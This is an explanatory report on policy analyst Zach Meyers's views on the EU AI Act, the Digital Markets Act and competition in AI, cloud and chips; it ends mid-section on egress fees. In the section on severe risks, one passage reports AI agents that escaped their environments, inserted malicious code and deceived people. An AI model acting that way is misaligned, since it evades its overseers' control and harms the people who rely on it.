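# Zach Meyers on the EU AI Act, competition and European AI competitiveness

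## Meyers's career and the EU laws at issue

Zach Meyers is a competition and regulatory lawyer turned policy analyst, and the director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. Meyers writes about how the European Union regulates markets, especially digital ones, and whether its rules help or hold back the European economy. Since 2023, much of this work has been about artificial intelligence (AI). Meyers often discusses two EU laws: the AI Act, which sets safety and rights requirements for AI, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules of conduct for the largest digital platforms.

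Meyers graduated in law and arts from the University of Melbourne in 2008 and also holds a master's degree in public and international law from the university, according to Transnational Dispute Management's author profile, *Zach Meyers*. Meyers then practised law for more than ten years in Australia, the United States and Britain, mostly on network industries such as telecoms, energy, payments and airports, and also advised governments of developing countries, regulators and the World Bank on competition reform. In network industries, regulators often set prices or terms of access in advance because they doubt that competition will be enough. Meyers now writes about whether to do the same in AI, among other things.

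Meyers moved into policy research in 2021, joining the Centre for European Reform (CER), a London think tank. Meyers was a senior research fellow there in 2023 and assistant director in 2024–25, and left for CERRE in 2025. The CER's biography, *Zach Meyers*, still lists a non-resident associate fellowship, so Meyers now publishes through both institutions.

### Who pays for the two think tanks

The Centre for European Reform (CER) is a private, not-for-profit body funded largely by private-sector donations, according to its *Mission statement*. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were corporate members in 2023, when Meyers and Springford (2023), in *How Europe can make the most of AI*, urged European policy-makers to concentrate on getting businesses to adopt the technology. In March 2026 the CER's *Corporate members* list still included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's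 parent company), but not Google. These four were in the higher of two membership bands, paying 30,000 to 50,000 each, or at most 200,000 in total (the list names no currency). Airbus, BP, Shell and JP Morgan were in the same band.

The Centre for European Reform (CER) defends its independence by saying that it has many donors, so none of them can steer its conclusions. Its *Integrity statement* also forbids researchers to lobby for a donor's interests, in writing or at events, and leaves publication decisions to the director and senior colleagues.

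CERRE is a non-profit association under Belgian law. Its members are regulators, companies, other institutions and university research centres, and the regulators have the same representation and rights as the corporate members. CERRE reports that membership fees made up 46% of its revenue in 2024. Its other income comes from contributions to particular research projects. Sponsors may comment on a draft before publication, but only through CERRE's staff, who handle all contact between sponsors and researchers. The researchers must consider every comment but may reject any of them. Each publication names the organisations that supported it. CERRE argues that the mix of members is itself a safeguard, since a project's steering committee usually includes organisations with conflicting interests.

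Critics doubt that think tanks can stay independent when they take money of this kind. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, cites an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money, which found that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than €7 million on leading Brussels think tanks in 2023.

Companies with a large stake in EU digital law help pay for Meyers's work. That is a good reason to look twice at any argument that suits them, and to wonder which subjects never get studied, because a funder's influence would be hardest to see there. It is not evidence that a given argument is wrong, or that a donor asked for it. The donors also want different things from Brussels. For example, a rule that opens Apple's phones to rival services is bad for Apple but may be good for Meta. In January 2025, according to the list of articles at Centre for European Reform's *Zach Meyers*, Meyers published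 a warning to US technology firms not to enlist Donald Trump against EU tech laws. This is only weak evidence of independence, because Meyers argued that the strategy would hurt the firms themselves.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bases most of its duties on what people use AI for. Software that marks exams may be technically similar to a spam filter, but the Act imposes no duties for the spam filter and a long list for the exam software, because a wrong mark can change the course of someone's life.

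The European Commission counts nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of internet or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases. The Act has no rules for uses with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters and video games. The Commission says these make up the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU. For a few low-risk uses, the Act requires only disclosure. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must have a label.

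High-risk systems lie between the banned and the unregulated uses. A system is high-risk if it has a use that the Act lists as risky, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding on loans or examining visa applications. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that EU law already regulates and that an outside body must check.

Take a company that sells exam-marking software to universities. The company is the provider. Before it puts the software on the market it has to:

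- assess the risks and reduce them
- use data good enough to limit discriminatory results
- make the system log its activity
- write documentation from which the authorities can judge compliance
- give the university clear information about the system
- make human oversight possible
- reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The university, as the deployer, must keep a human in charge and monitor how the system behaves. Both it and the provider must report serious incidents. Certain deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was consulting on a template for that assessment in November. A provider whose system has a listed use but poses no significant risk of harm can treat the system as not high-risk if it documents its reasoning and registers the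 system in an EU database.

Duties such as "a high level of accuracy" are broad. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards from the European standards bodies, are supposed to specify what those duties mean for a company's product. A firm that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit badly into such a scheme because they have no single use, so the Act has separate rules for their providers. All providers must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and mitigate large-scale dangers. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*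 (2026) gives the examples of chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over AI. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that shows providers how to meet these duties. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it brings no presumption of compliance.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. For example, the AI Office generally supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, while Spanish authorities supervise a Spanish start-up's tutoring app built on the same model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect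 AI models, block market access* that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

It has had those powers only since 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups pressed the Commission to go further, up to fines and removal from the market where necessary.

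The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July, delayed them by sixteen months. It also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year. The legislators' main reasons were that standards and other guidance were late and that the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were also behind schedule. They argued that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

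The amendment also took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and left it to the EU's machinery law, which must adopt equivalent requirements. It confirmed that a high-risk system on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

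The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to 2028:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| Disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force; older generative systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
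| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| High-risk systems: listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk systems: regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |

No company has yet had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties, so every estimate of their cost, whether from supporters or critics, is still a forecast.

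### How the Digital Markets Act works

The DMA applies to companies based on their size and position, whatever technology they use. The Commission designates firms as gatekeepers when a great many businesses use their platforms to reach customers, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Each gatekeeper has duties for its designated services. For example, it may not rank its own products above those of rivals in search results, and it must let users remove most pre-installed apps. These rules are ex ante, meaning they bind the company before anyone has shown harm.

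Authorities apply ordinary competition law after the conduct has taken place. To stop a dominant company from abusing its position, an authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and establish that the conduct could harm competition. The company can reply that the conduct's benefits outweigh the harm. This process takes time. The Commission opened its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping-comparison sites in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017. Under the DMA, the Commission needs no such proof to find that a gatekeeper has broken the law by favouring its own service in that way. But a fixed rule can also catch harmless conduct, or miss harmful conduct once the market has changed. In a March 2024 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Meyers argued that restraining the largest technology companies was only half of the DMA's task, and that the law also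 had to encourage them to compete with one another.

### The main writings

The catalogue European Sources Online has 46 entries under Meyers's name up to December 2024, on subjects ranging from payments to the war in Ukraine. The table lists only the main pieces on AI, digital markets and regulation. Meyers co-wrote the September 2023 paper with John Springford, and in 2025 worked with the economist Marc Bourreau on competition in AI and cloud computing.

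| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2022 | *Can the UK keep up with Europe on digital competition?* |
| 8 July 2022 | *The EU's plan to unlock industrial data needs a rethink* |
| 20 July 2023 | *On digital competition, Britain could learn from its regulatory mistakes* |
| 14 September 2023 | *How Europe can make the most of AI* |
| 6 March 2024 | *Will Europe's DMA promote gatekeeper competition?* |
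| 19 March 2024 | *Better regulation in Europe* |
| 30 May 2024 | *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* |
| 25 July 2024 | *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* |
| 23 October 2024 | *Competition policy must reflect Europe's reality, not its aspirations* |
| 6 December 2024 | *Implementing the AI Act* |
| 5 June 2025 | *Decoupling from the US cloud* |
| 17 June 2025 | *A competition policy for cloud and AI* |
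| 3 July 2025 | *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* |
| 7 July 2026 | *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* |

These writings address three questions about AI: whether the AI Act is well made, whether the markets for AI and the computing power behind it need intervention, and how Europe can gain from a technology developed mostly elsewhere.

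## Is the AI Act good regulation?

Meyers thinks the AI Act is a reasonable law that could still go wrong in implementation. Meyers first made this case in the Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act* in December 2024, four months after the Act came into force. *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Meyers, 2025) then applied three tests of good law-making: a law should be no more burdensome than its aims require, firms should be able to predict their obligations, and the law should mean the same thing in every member state.

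### Proportionality

Much of Meyers's confidence in the Act comes from a few flexible words. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "mitigate" that risk, not eliminate it. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system has to deal only with risks it can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, and can stop when the remaining risk is acceptable. No exam-marking software is free of error, so a duty to eliminate error would amount to a ban. Flexible wording also lets the standard rise without a new law. If a good method of detecting biased marks becomes cheap, a provider that ignores it is no longer doing what is appropriate.

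When the law's wording is flexible, a company cannot tell when it has done enough to comply. Meyers's answer is co-regulation, in which industry helps turn the law's broad aims into practical steps and the authorities accept or reject the result. Harmonised standards are the main example. AI companies know much more than officials about how their systems work and fail, so officials working alone would probably write the details badly. Meyers thinks companies have a reason to take part honestly, because the Commission can reject a weak standard and leave them without the presumption of compliance.

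This last step is the weakest, because the Commission can reject a weak standard only if it can recognise one, and Meyers's starting point was that officials know less than the companies. Co-regulation therefore needs officials or independent experts who can check what industry tells them. Such people are scarce. Stan (2026), in *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*, put the staff of the EU's enforcement unit for the most advanced models at 36. But Meyers was right about the timetable. The Centre for European Reform paper called the April 2025 deadline for the standards unrealistic, and one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in 2026 was that the standards were late.

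Meyers complains that the Act's risk categories are crude, with education as the example. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that evaluates learning outcomes, even when a school uses the results only to steer a pupil's learning. The list therefore covers both software that decides whether a student passes a degree and a maths program that detects a pupil's mistakes with fractions and sets more practice. Both providers have the same duties, although a wrong degree result can keep someone out of a career and a wrong guess about fractions wastes ten minutes. Meyers worries that this will limit the use of AI where it could do a lot of good.

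Meyers wrote that all AI with this use must count as high-risk, which is slightly too strong. Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as software that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from the teacher's usual pattern, an example given in the Act's preamble. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Meyers's maths program probably does this by building up a picture of each pupil's weaknesses, so it would still count as high-risk. The Commission has since drafted guidelines to clarify which systems are high-risk. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), they will not be binding, but national authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

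### Predictability

The Act's list of high-risk uses is crude, but a company can look it up. Meyers values that predictability because AI needs large investments and almost no AI company was profitable in 2025, so investors have to bet on what the rules will be years later. Meyers worries that Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list and that Article 51 lets it change which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. A company might design a product that falls outside the strict rules and find after launch that they now apply to it. Meyers wants the Commission to explain early how it plans to use these powers and to be slow to use them.

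The power to add uses to the high-risk list under Article 7 is narrower than Meyers's account suggests. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas already in Annex III, such as education or employment, and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Investors in warehouse software therefore have very little to fear from Article 7, unlike investors in tutoring software, which falls within a listed area. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can also block an addition.

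The big surprise came from the legislature instead. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* records that Parliament and the Council agreed to amend the Act on 7 May 2026, less than six months after the Commission had proposed the changes. The amendment came into force six days before the original start date for the listed high-risk uses. Companies that had prepared on time had paid to meet a deadline that no longer existed, which left them worse off than companies that had waited. Meyers was right to be concerned about predictability, but loosening a law can also make it unpredictable.

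The rule for systemic risk shows how the tests conflict. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, so it can easily predict whether the rule will apply. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) nevertheless asked the AI Office to reconsider the rule, because computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do.

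Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and another company distils it by using its answers to train a small model with 10²⁴. The small model may inherit dangerous abilities from the large one, but it is well below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a distilled model as part of the original only if the original provider makes it or has it made. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the Commission expects few companies to reach that level.

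Supporters of the threshold reply that it is only a filter to identify models early for closer study, and that outsiders can verify the number. Meyers and colleagues accept that the threshold helped to get the regime started, but expect it to matter less as the AI Office learns to assess models directly, which is practical because there are few providers. Direct assessment would probably be more accurate, but a developer cannot know before training what an assessor will find. The proposal would therefore reduce the predictability that Meyers's 2025 article put first for investors.

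Meyers has also changed his view of the Act's definition of AI. In 2023, Meyers and Springford feared that it would catch established software such as search algorithms, even if lawmakers added the words "varying levels of autonomy". The final definition contains those words, and in 2025 Meyers and colleagues praised it for describing what AI does rather than how engineers build it. Both views can be right, because a definition broad enough to remain useful as technology changes will also cover some older software, with the costs that brings.

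### Consistency across the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the same text in every member state, but national authorities interpret it differently. Meyers fears the same will happen with the AI Act. Its duties are broad, and each government chooses who enforces most of them. If one country appoints its data protection agency and another appoints a product safety regulator, the exam-marking company may have to answer questions about student privacy in one country and about error rates in the other.

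Governments can also divide enforcement by industry. A financial regulator that already knows a bank can then check the bank's AI, which saves the bank trouble. But a product that several industries use may have several regulators, who may disagree, compete for control or not understand AI. In 2024 Meyers suggested that governments either put enforcement in one body, as Spain planned to do, or create a quick way to settle conflicts. By 2025 Meyers also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance before national differences appeared, since the GDPR's coordination procedures had taken years to work.

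Governments have been slow even to choose the authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), still listed this among the causes of delay in March 2026. The AI Office's role in supervising systems that companies build on their own models should reduce the problem for the largest developers, but it doesn't help a small company that builds on someone else's model and sells in ten countries.

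### Who answers for a general-purpose model

Suppose the exam-marking company builds its software on another company's model, and the software gives low marks to good essays by non-native speakers. The exam company may not be able to find out why, because it doesn't have the model's training data or source code.

Meyers and Springford raised this problem in 2023, while the Act was still a draft. They said the draft put most of the responsibility on deployers, a word they also used for businesses that adapt a model before using it. (The final Act would call many of these businesses providers.) European companies would mostly deploy foreign models, and could not control risks inside models they had not built. But Meyers and Springford also opposed uniform duties for all model developers. A developer can restrict what customers do with a model it keeps on its own servers, but not with one it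 lets anyone download. They added that a high minimum standard for every model would make harmless uses, such as drafting documents, more expensive.

Lawmakers then added the separate rules for general-purpose models. Meyers objected in 2025 that these rules assume a simple chain, in which a developer builds a model, vouches for it and passes information to the companies that use it. In practice, developers often train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Such a developer may know too little about where its model's faults come from to give the assurances that the Act requires.

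These positions are consistent in principle, because in both Meyers wants duties to go to whoever has the knowledge and control to carry them out. But perhaps nobody has enough of either. If neither the exam company nor the developer can vouch for the model, the student with the low mark still needs someone to complain to. In the 2025 article, Meyers suggested official guidance that a genuine best effort is enough, which would reassure the companies but not help the student much. Meyers also regretted that the Commission had dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which might have clarified each company's responsibilities.

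Meyers and colleagues gave a fuller answer in November 2025. They argued that one company, such as the system's provider, can take the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, so that several companies do not repeat the same checks. After the sale, every company in the chain should have to share whatever the others need to fix a problem. But this approach puts the main responsibility before sale back on a company like the exam software firm, which Meyers and Springford had wanted to protect. It can work only if model developers hand over enough information, and Meyers and colleagues noted that the Act does not specify what happens to a company that fails to do so.

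CERRE returned to the subject in June 2026 with two papers on the high-risk rules. Meyers did not co-write them; *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists Daniel Schnurr as the only author. One of them, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), describes a case that makes the problem harder. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. But an AI agent may consult a search engine while it works, so the search company may supply a high-risk system without knowing it or signing an agreement.

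### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models was supposed to be a practical form of co-regulation, but Meyers thought the AI Office was running the process badly. The Office first planned a closed process, mostly with model providers, then opened it to nearly a thousand participants after criticism. The deadline was 1 May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force. Meyers doubted that the academic-led drafters could test so many ideas in that time, and feared they would add demands that lawmakers had never agreed to. But Meyers praised the late 2024 draft for linking each part to a provision of the Act.

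The 2025 article was harsher. It said that providers and national regulators were supposed to do most of the drafting, and that the Commission had given civil society too much say. The Act is less clear about these roles, and it allowed but did not require an open process. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and others may support the process.

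The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meyers had argued that the EU needed the largest developers to accept the code as legitimate, and most of them did. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and said the code went far beyond the Act, which is what Meyers had warned about.

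The signatures are evidence against the fear that a crowded process would drive industry away. They do not prove that the code is proportionate, because signing gives a company an easier way to show that it complies. In November 2025 Meyers and colleagues even suggested drawing on the code for methods to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

### Too weak or too strict?

Some critics think the Act protects people's rights too weakly. A provider can decide for itself that its product is exempt from the high-risk rules, and in 2025 the Commission proposed that some of these providers no longer have to register their decision. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised against this because it would undermine accountability and public trust. Lawmakers kept the registration duty.

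Meyers does not really answer a broader version of this objection. Under co-regulation, companies have a large say in how much remaining risk is "acceptable", and a student who gets the wrong mark may disagree with them. Meyers wants the standards bodies to be open to all firms, including foreign ones, but writes much less about the people the systems are used to assess. Meyers's own argument about information is a reason to include these people, because although companies know how the software works, students and teachers may be the first to know how it fails.

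Meyers and colleagues found one serious gap in protection. If an AI system outside the high-risk list contributes to someone's death, and its underlying model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act does not require the model's developer to report the incident. Only the system's provider must report it, under general product safety rules.

Other critics want to cut the Act back much further. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) that lawmakers should postpone the rules quickly and then reconsider their structure. Makers of machinery and medical devices must already meet safety laws for their products, and do not want a second set of requirements for the AI inside them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also proposes leaving more to the laws for each sector. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs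 can't keep marking their own homework* that Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal did predate ChatGPT, but lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after it appeared.

Meyers is between these camps. In 2024 Meyers wrote that the Act reflects a precautionary approach, which deliberately makes some business models harder to run, but by 2025 no longer thought it excessively precautionary. Meyers also predicted that reform would reduce the paperwork but leave the main duties alone, although those duties were the real burden. That prediction was mostly right. Besides the delay and the change for machinery, the 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, so functions that only assist users or improve performance are not automatically high-risk (Faegre Drinker,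 2026). Most other high-risk systems will still have to meet the original duties.

### If severe risks are real

Meyers's judgement that the Act is about strict enough depends partly on how dangerous AI is. In 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of a risk of extinction from AI. Meyers and Springford called this alarmism about a technology that was "currently no more than an advanced form of autocomplete". They accepted that AI could spread misinformation, worsen bias or threaten cybersecurity, but their paper dealt with the economy rather than safety. They wanted businesses to adopt AI quickly, and thought only wider use would show whether it posed risks that needed more regulation.

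"Autocomplete" is a poor description of the AI systems of 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer. These cases show that AI can act in harmful ways as well as write text, though they do not show that it could cause extinction.

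Severe risks, if they are real, would most weaken the advice to adopt first and regulate later. That advice works when people can see a harm and reverse it. For example, a university that discovers biased marking can mark the exams again. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model that helps them make a biological weapon, nobody can take it back.

Meyers's case for predictability also gets weaker if models gain dangerous abilities within months. The Commission's power to redefine systemic risk would then be one of the more useful parts of the Act, and a promise to use it sparingly could do serious harm. Co-regulation has a similar problem, because a company would bear only part of the losses from a disaster and so has a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

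Much of the rest of the argument is unaffected. A maths program for schools does not become more dangerous because a different model can write malicious code, and conflicting national interpretations of the Act do not make anyone safer. The Act already has separate rules for the most capable models, so a government could tighten those and still relax the rules for AI used in classrooms.

In a November 2025 paper, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche take the dangers of AI more seriously than the 2023 paper did. They cite reports linking AI to suicides and cyberattacks, and argue that the risks of AI agents will become harder to foresee. They want more monitoring after release, including a shared database of incidents like those in aviation and cybersecurity. They suggest that industry should build it, and that the Commission should step in if industry does not. They also suggest that the platforms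 that distribute models could pass on warnings. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the project's sponsors, run two of these platforms, so this proposal would give them more work.

A database of incidents helps when the early accidents are small enough to learn from. Aviation has improved this way because later aircraft can still be made safer after a crash. A database is less useful against a disaster that comes without smaller warnings. The paper's suggestion that the number of users could be a better sign of systemic risk than computing power has a similar limit. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more harm if it has more users, but a model that can help make a biological weapon could cause great harm with a single user.

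## Competition in AI and cloud, and the limits of the Digital Markets Act

Meyers's view of AI markets depends on the difference between static and dynamic competition. In static competition, firms sell similar products in an existing market and compete on price and quality. For example, two AI companies offering the exam-marking firm almost the same model might compete by cutting their prices. In dynamic competition, firms invest and innovate to create a new market or take over an old one, as when a start-up releases a model that makes both companies' models obsolete. Market shares and profit margins are good measures of static competition but a poor guide to dynamic competition, because a company with 80% of today's customers can lose them to a product that doesn't exist yet.

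In 2023, Meyers and Springford thought it was too early to judge whether one or two companies would dominate general-purpose models. New developers kept appearing, and some costs were low. Stanford researchers, for example, had built a language model on top of Meta's LLaMA for $600. But chips were scarce, and seven companies in the United States and China reportedly held 90% of the computing power behind all large language models. Meyers and Springford advised authorities to watch the market and learn enough about it to act quickly if competition weakened.

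### Rivalry among the largest firms

Eight months later, Meyers (2024) set out a more definite theory in *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI*. He argued that large technology firms would probably stay important in AI because scale matters there, and that authorities should worry about entrenchment rather than size. Large firms become entrenched when they stop competing with each other. For example, Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on iPhones, which gives Apple less reason to build its own.

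AI could end this peace, because no large firm knows which products will succeed and each fears that a rival will develop them first. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies (often called hyperscalers), rent out most of the computing power. Nvidia, Meta and Apple have no large cloud business, so they have good reason to stop those three from controlling AI. Nvidia gives business to smaller cloud firms, Meta releases models that run on any cloud, and Apple was reportedly designing AI that runs on the user's own device. Meyers concluded that authorities should preserve this uncertainty rather than try to push the large firms out.

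Meyers's own earlier work gives a reason for doubt. In *No pain, no gain?*, Meyers (2022) observed that the large technology firms rarely compete in each other's core markets and seldom succeed when they do, citing Microsoft's Bing, Google+ and Amazon's Fire Phone. In 2024 Meyers used Bing again, this time as the main example of a useful challenger, but admitted that it had not had much success. The large firms also supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that small AI firms raised in 2023, which may make start-ups hesitant to compete with them.

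### The 2025 papers

Meyers and Bourreau wrote their two 2025 papers for CERRE. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* assessed how competitive the market was, and *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* considered what authorities should do about it. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three hyperscalers, supported both papers, as did the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. Meyers and Bourreau advise against early intervention in the hyperscalers' market, but they do not side with the two companies on everything. They support a ban on some cloud fees and want authorities to monitor large minimum-spending commitments.

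Meyers and Bourreau list several signs of strong dynamic competition. Investors bet on radical ideas, both small and large firms can raise money, and models keep overtaking each other. Companies also sell below cost to attract users, and customers are still finding out what they want. AI had all of these in 2025, so the authors judged competition to be even stronger than the large number of models suggested.

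Some of these signs are ambiguous. A large company can sell at a loss for longer than a start-up can, and may do so until the start-up closes. Cloud companies were expected to invest about $250 billion in AI in 2025, which suggests fierce rivalry among them but also shows how much a newcomer would have to spend. Market shares were more worrying, with the hyperscalers holding about 75% of the public cloud market and almost all new AI projects in it. The authors called this a potential concern.

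### Data and chips

The French competition authority worries that companies with valuable data will refuse to share it, or that large AI developers will sign exclusive deals for data and pay prices that smaller ones cannot match. There is some basis for this, since Microsoft reportedly threatened in 2023 to cut off customers who used its search index to build AI tools. But Meyers and Bourreau point out that developers train many models on free public collections such as Common Crawl, and now rely more on the quality of data than its quantity.

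Meyers and Bourreau would therefore leave most disputes over access to data to competition law, with an authority checking in each case whether the data is indispensable. A general duty to share would also cover data that rivals could collect for themselves, and would give companies less reason to collect it. The main exception is a user's own history with an AI service. A teacher who has planned lessons with one service for a year gets worse answers after switching, because the new service has no record of the classes. Meyers and Bourreau want the industry to agree now, while no company is dominant, on a way to transfer these histories. A voluntary scheme could still fail, because the company with the most users has the least reason to join.

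The evidence against the optimistic view is strongest for chips. AI developers need specialised chips that do many calculations at once, and Nvidia is the leading designer of those chips. Authorities fear that it could charge too much, restrict supply or favour some customers. In December 2024 the European Commission found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for standalone graphics processors in data centres, with over 70% of sales by volume and over 90% by value. Nvidia's share stayed stable even though the market tripled between 2022 and 2023 and customers wanted other suppliers. Changing supplier is hard because developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

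Meyers and Bourreau reply that an AI developer has more choice than the Commission's definition of the market implies. For example, it can rent Google's own chips through Google's cloud. Their first paper also cites a Barclays forecast that Nvidia would supply almost all the chips for training the most advanced models, but only about half of the chips for running finished models (inference). They want authorities to examine particular practices and think a broad intervention would be premature. But the Commission also found that Nvidia's profit margins were rising, which is hard to explain if rivals were already holding its prices down.

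### Computing power and partnerships

Most developers rent accelerated compute rather than buy the chips. They may get stuck with one cloud company, which could then charge them more. OpenAI, for example, took at least 17 months to move to Microsoft's cloud. If the exam-marking company adapts a model with one cloud's proprietary tools, it may not get a copy of the adapted model and may be able to use it only on that cloud.

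Meyers and Bourreau list the clouds that thirteen AI developers used. Eight used more than one, which supports the authors' claim that developers keep their options open. But eleven used at least one hyperscaler, which suggests that developers can choose between the large clouds much more easily than they can do without them.

Meyers and Bourreau conclude that partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies have generally helped competition, because they give developers money and computing power without tying most of them to one supplier. OpenAI had a nearly exclusive partnership with Microsoft, but still agreed an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI. Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years and had a similar deal with Google. Meyers and Bourreau want authorities to keep examining these deals, especially any exclusivity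 clauses. The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several partnerships and did not block them.

CoreWeave is a less independent alternative than it looks, because Nvidia has invested in it and Microsoft is one of its customers. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that power over AI is already concentrated in the few companies that control its computing power. On this view, it matters little that Anthropic can play Amazon off against Google, because both are large companies with their own AI models. The CMA has a similar but milder concern that the hyperscalers could have "undue influence" over independent developers. Meyers and Bourreau found no compelling evidence that start-ups had changed their plans to please a hyperscaler, but such evidence would be hard to find because a product that a start-up decided not to build leaves little trace.

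The French authority also objects to cloud credits, the free allowances that large cloud providers give to promising start-ups. It doubts that an equally efficient smaller provider could afford to match them. Meyers and Bourreau regard discounts as a normal sign of competition, and note that credits do lasting damage only if the start-up cannot switch providers when the credits run out. This is fair, but the French and British authorities both found that switching is hard. France has limited credits to one year and banned exclusivity clauses in them.

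Meyers and Bourreau accept that advance rules may work better than competition law for technical barriers to switching, because these barriers often arise without misconduct. They still prefer light rules, such as a duty to tell customers how they can move their data, because stricter ones could force cloud providers to standardise services that are still changing quickly. They also expect AI developers to be careful buyers who think about switching before they sign.

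### Open models that might close

Many small developers build on models that others have published openly. American, British and French authorities fear that a company will attract users with an open model and then close it once those users depend on it. Meyers and Springford had already noted that firms in other technology markets had done this, and that OpenAI had stopped publishing its software as open source.

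By 2025 Meyers and Bourreau saw little evidence of this strategy in AI and recommended only that authorities keep watch. They added that a company may have a good reason to close a model, since it will invest less if competitors can copy the results for free. The law has a gap here, because if several developers of similar size each close their models, there may be no dominant company for an authority to bring a case against.

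### The ban on egress fees

Egress fees are charges for moving data out of a cloud. They let a large provider offer low prices at the start and recover its costs later, when the customer has more data to move. The French authority doubts that customers can predict these fees when they choose a provider. Since January 2024, the EU's Data Act has capped charges for switching providers at the cost of the switch, and it bans these charges from 12 January 2027.

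Suppose the exam-marking company could save €6,000 over the next year by moving to a cheaper cloud provider. Its current provider charges €4,000 to transfer the data, and adapting the software takes €5,000 of engineers' time. Moving would therefore cost €9,000, more than the company would save. A ban on the transfer fee would cut the cost to €5,000 and make the move worthwhile. But if the engineering work cost €7,000, the company would stay even with the ban.

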